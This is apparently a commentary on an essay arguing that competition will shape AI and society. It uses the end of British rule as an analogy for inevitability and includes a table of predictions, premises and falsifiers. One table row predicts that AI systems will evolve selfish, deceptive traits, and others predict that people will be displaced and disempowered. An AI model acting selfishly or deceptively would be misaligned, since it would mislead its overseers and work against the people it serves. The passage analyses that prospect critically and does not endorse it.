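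A better example in the essay is the end of British rule. According to the essay, the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent eventually. Yet the Americans fought a war, Canada and Australia separated from Britain slowly and peacefully, and the partition of India killed hundreds of thousands of people and displaced millions. Someone who correctly predicted independence in all four cases would have missed most of what mattered to the people living there. The essay therefore opposes speeding up automation just because it is inevitable, since societies would have less time to prepare. It still supports getting life-saving technologies such as self-driving cars to people quickly.

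The table shows which premises of the selection argument each prediction needs. Every prediction also needs premise 6, because each is a claim about what will win a competition that isn't over yet.

| Prediction | What it takes from the other premises | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will evolve selfish traits | Developers keep trying variants (2). Competition overrides their wish for safe systems (3). Later systems inherit the traits (4). Selfishness wins from most starting designs (5). | Outside testers find less deception in each generation while competition stays strong |
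| Agents will displace tools and then nearly all labour | Machines can do every part of nearly every job (1). Competition removes firms that keep people (3). Full automation wins wherever firms start from (5). | Firms that employ people keep most of a market for ten years against cheaper automated rivals, without legal protection |
| Firms and states will need people less and serve them less | Machines can replace workers, officials and soldiers (1). Nobody can suspend competition between firms or states (3). Others copy those that rely on people least (4). | Citizens keep their political power for a generation in a country that lives mainly on income from AI |
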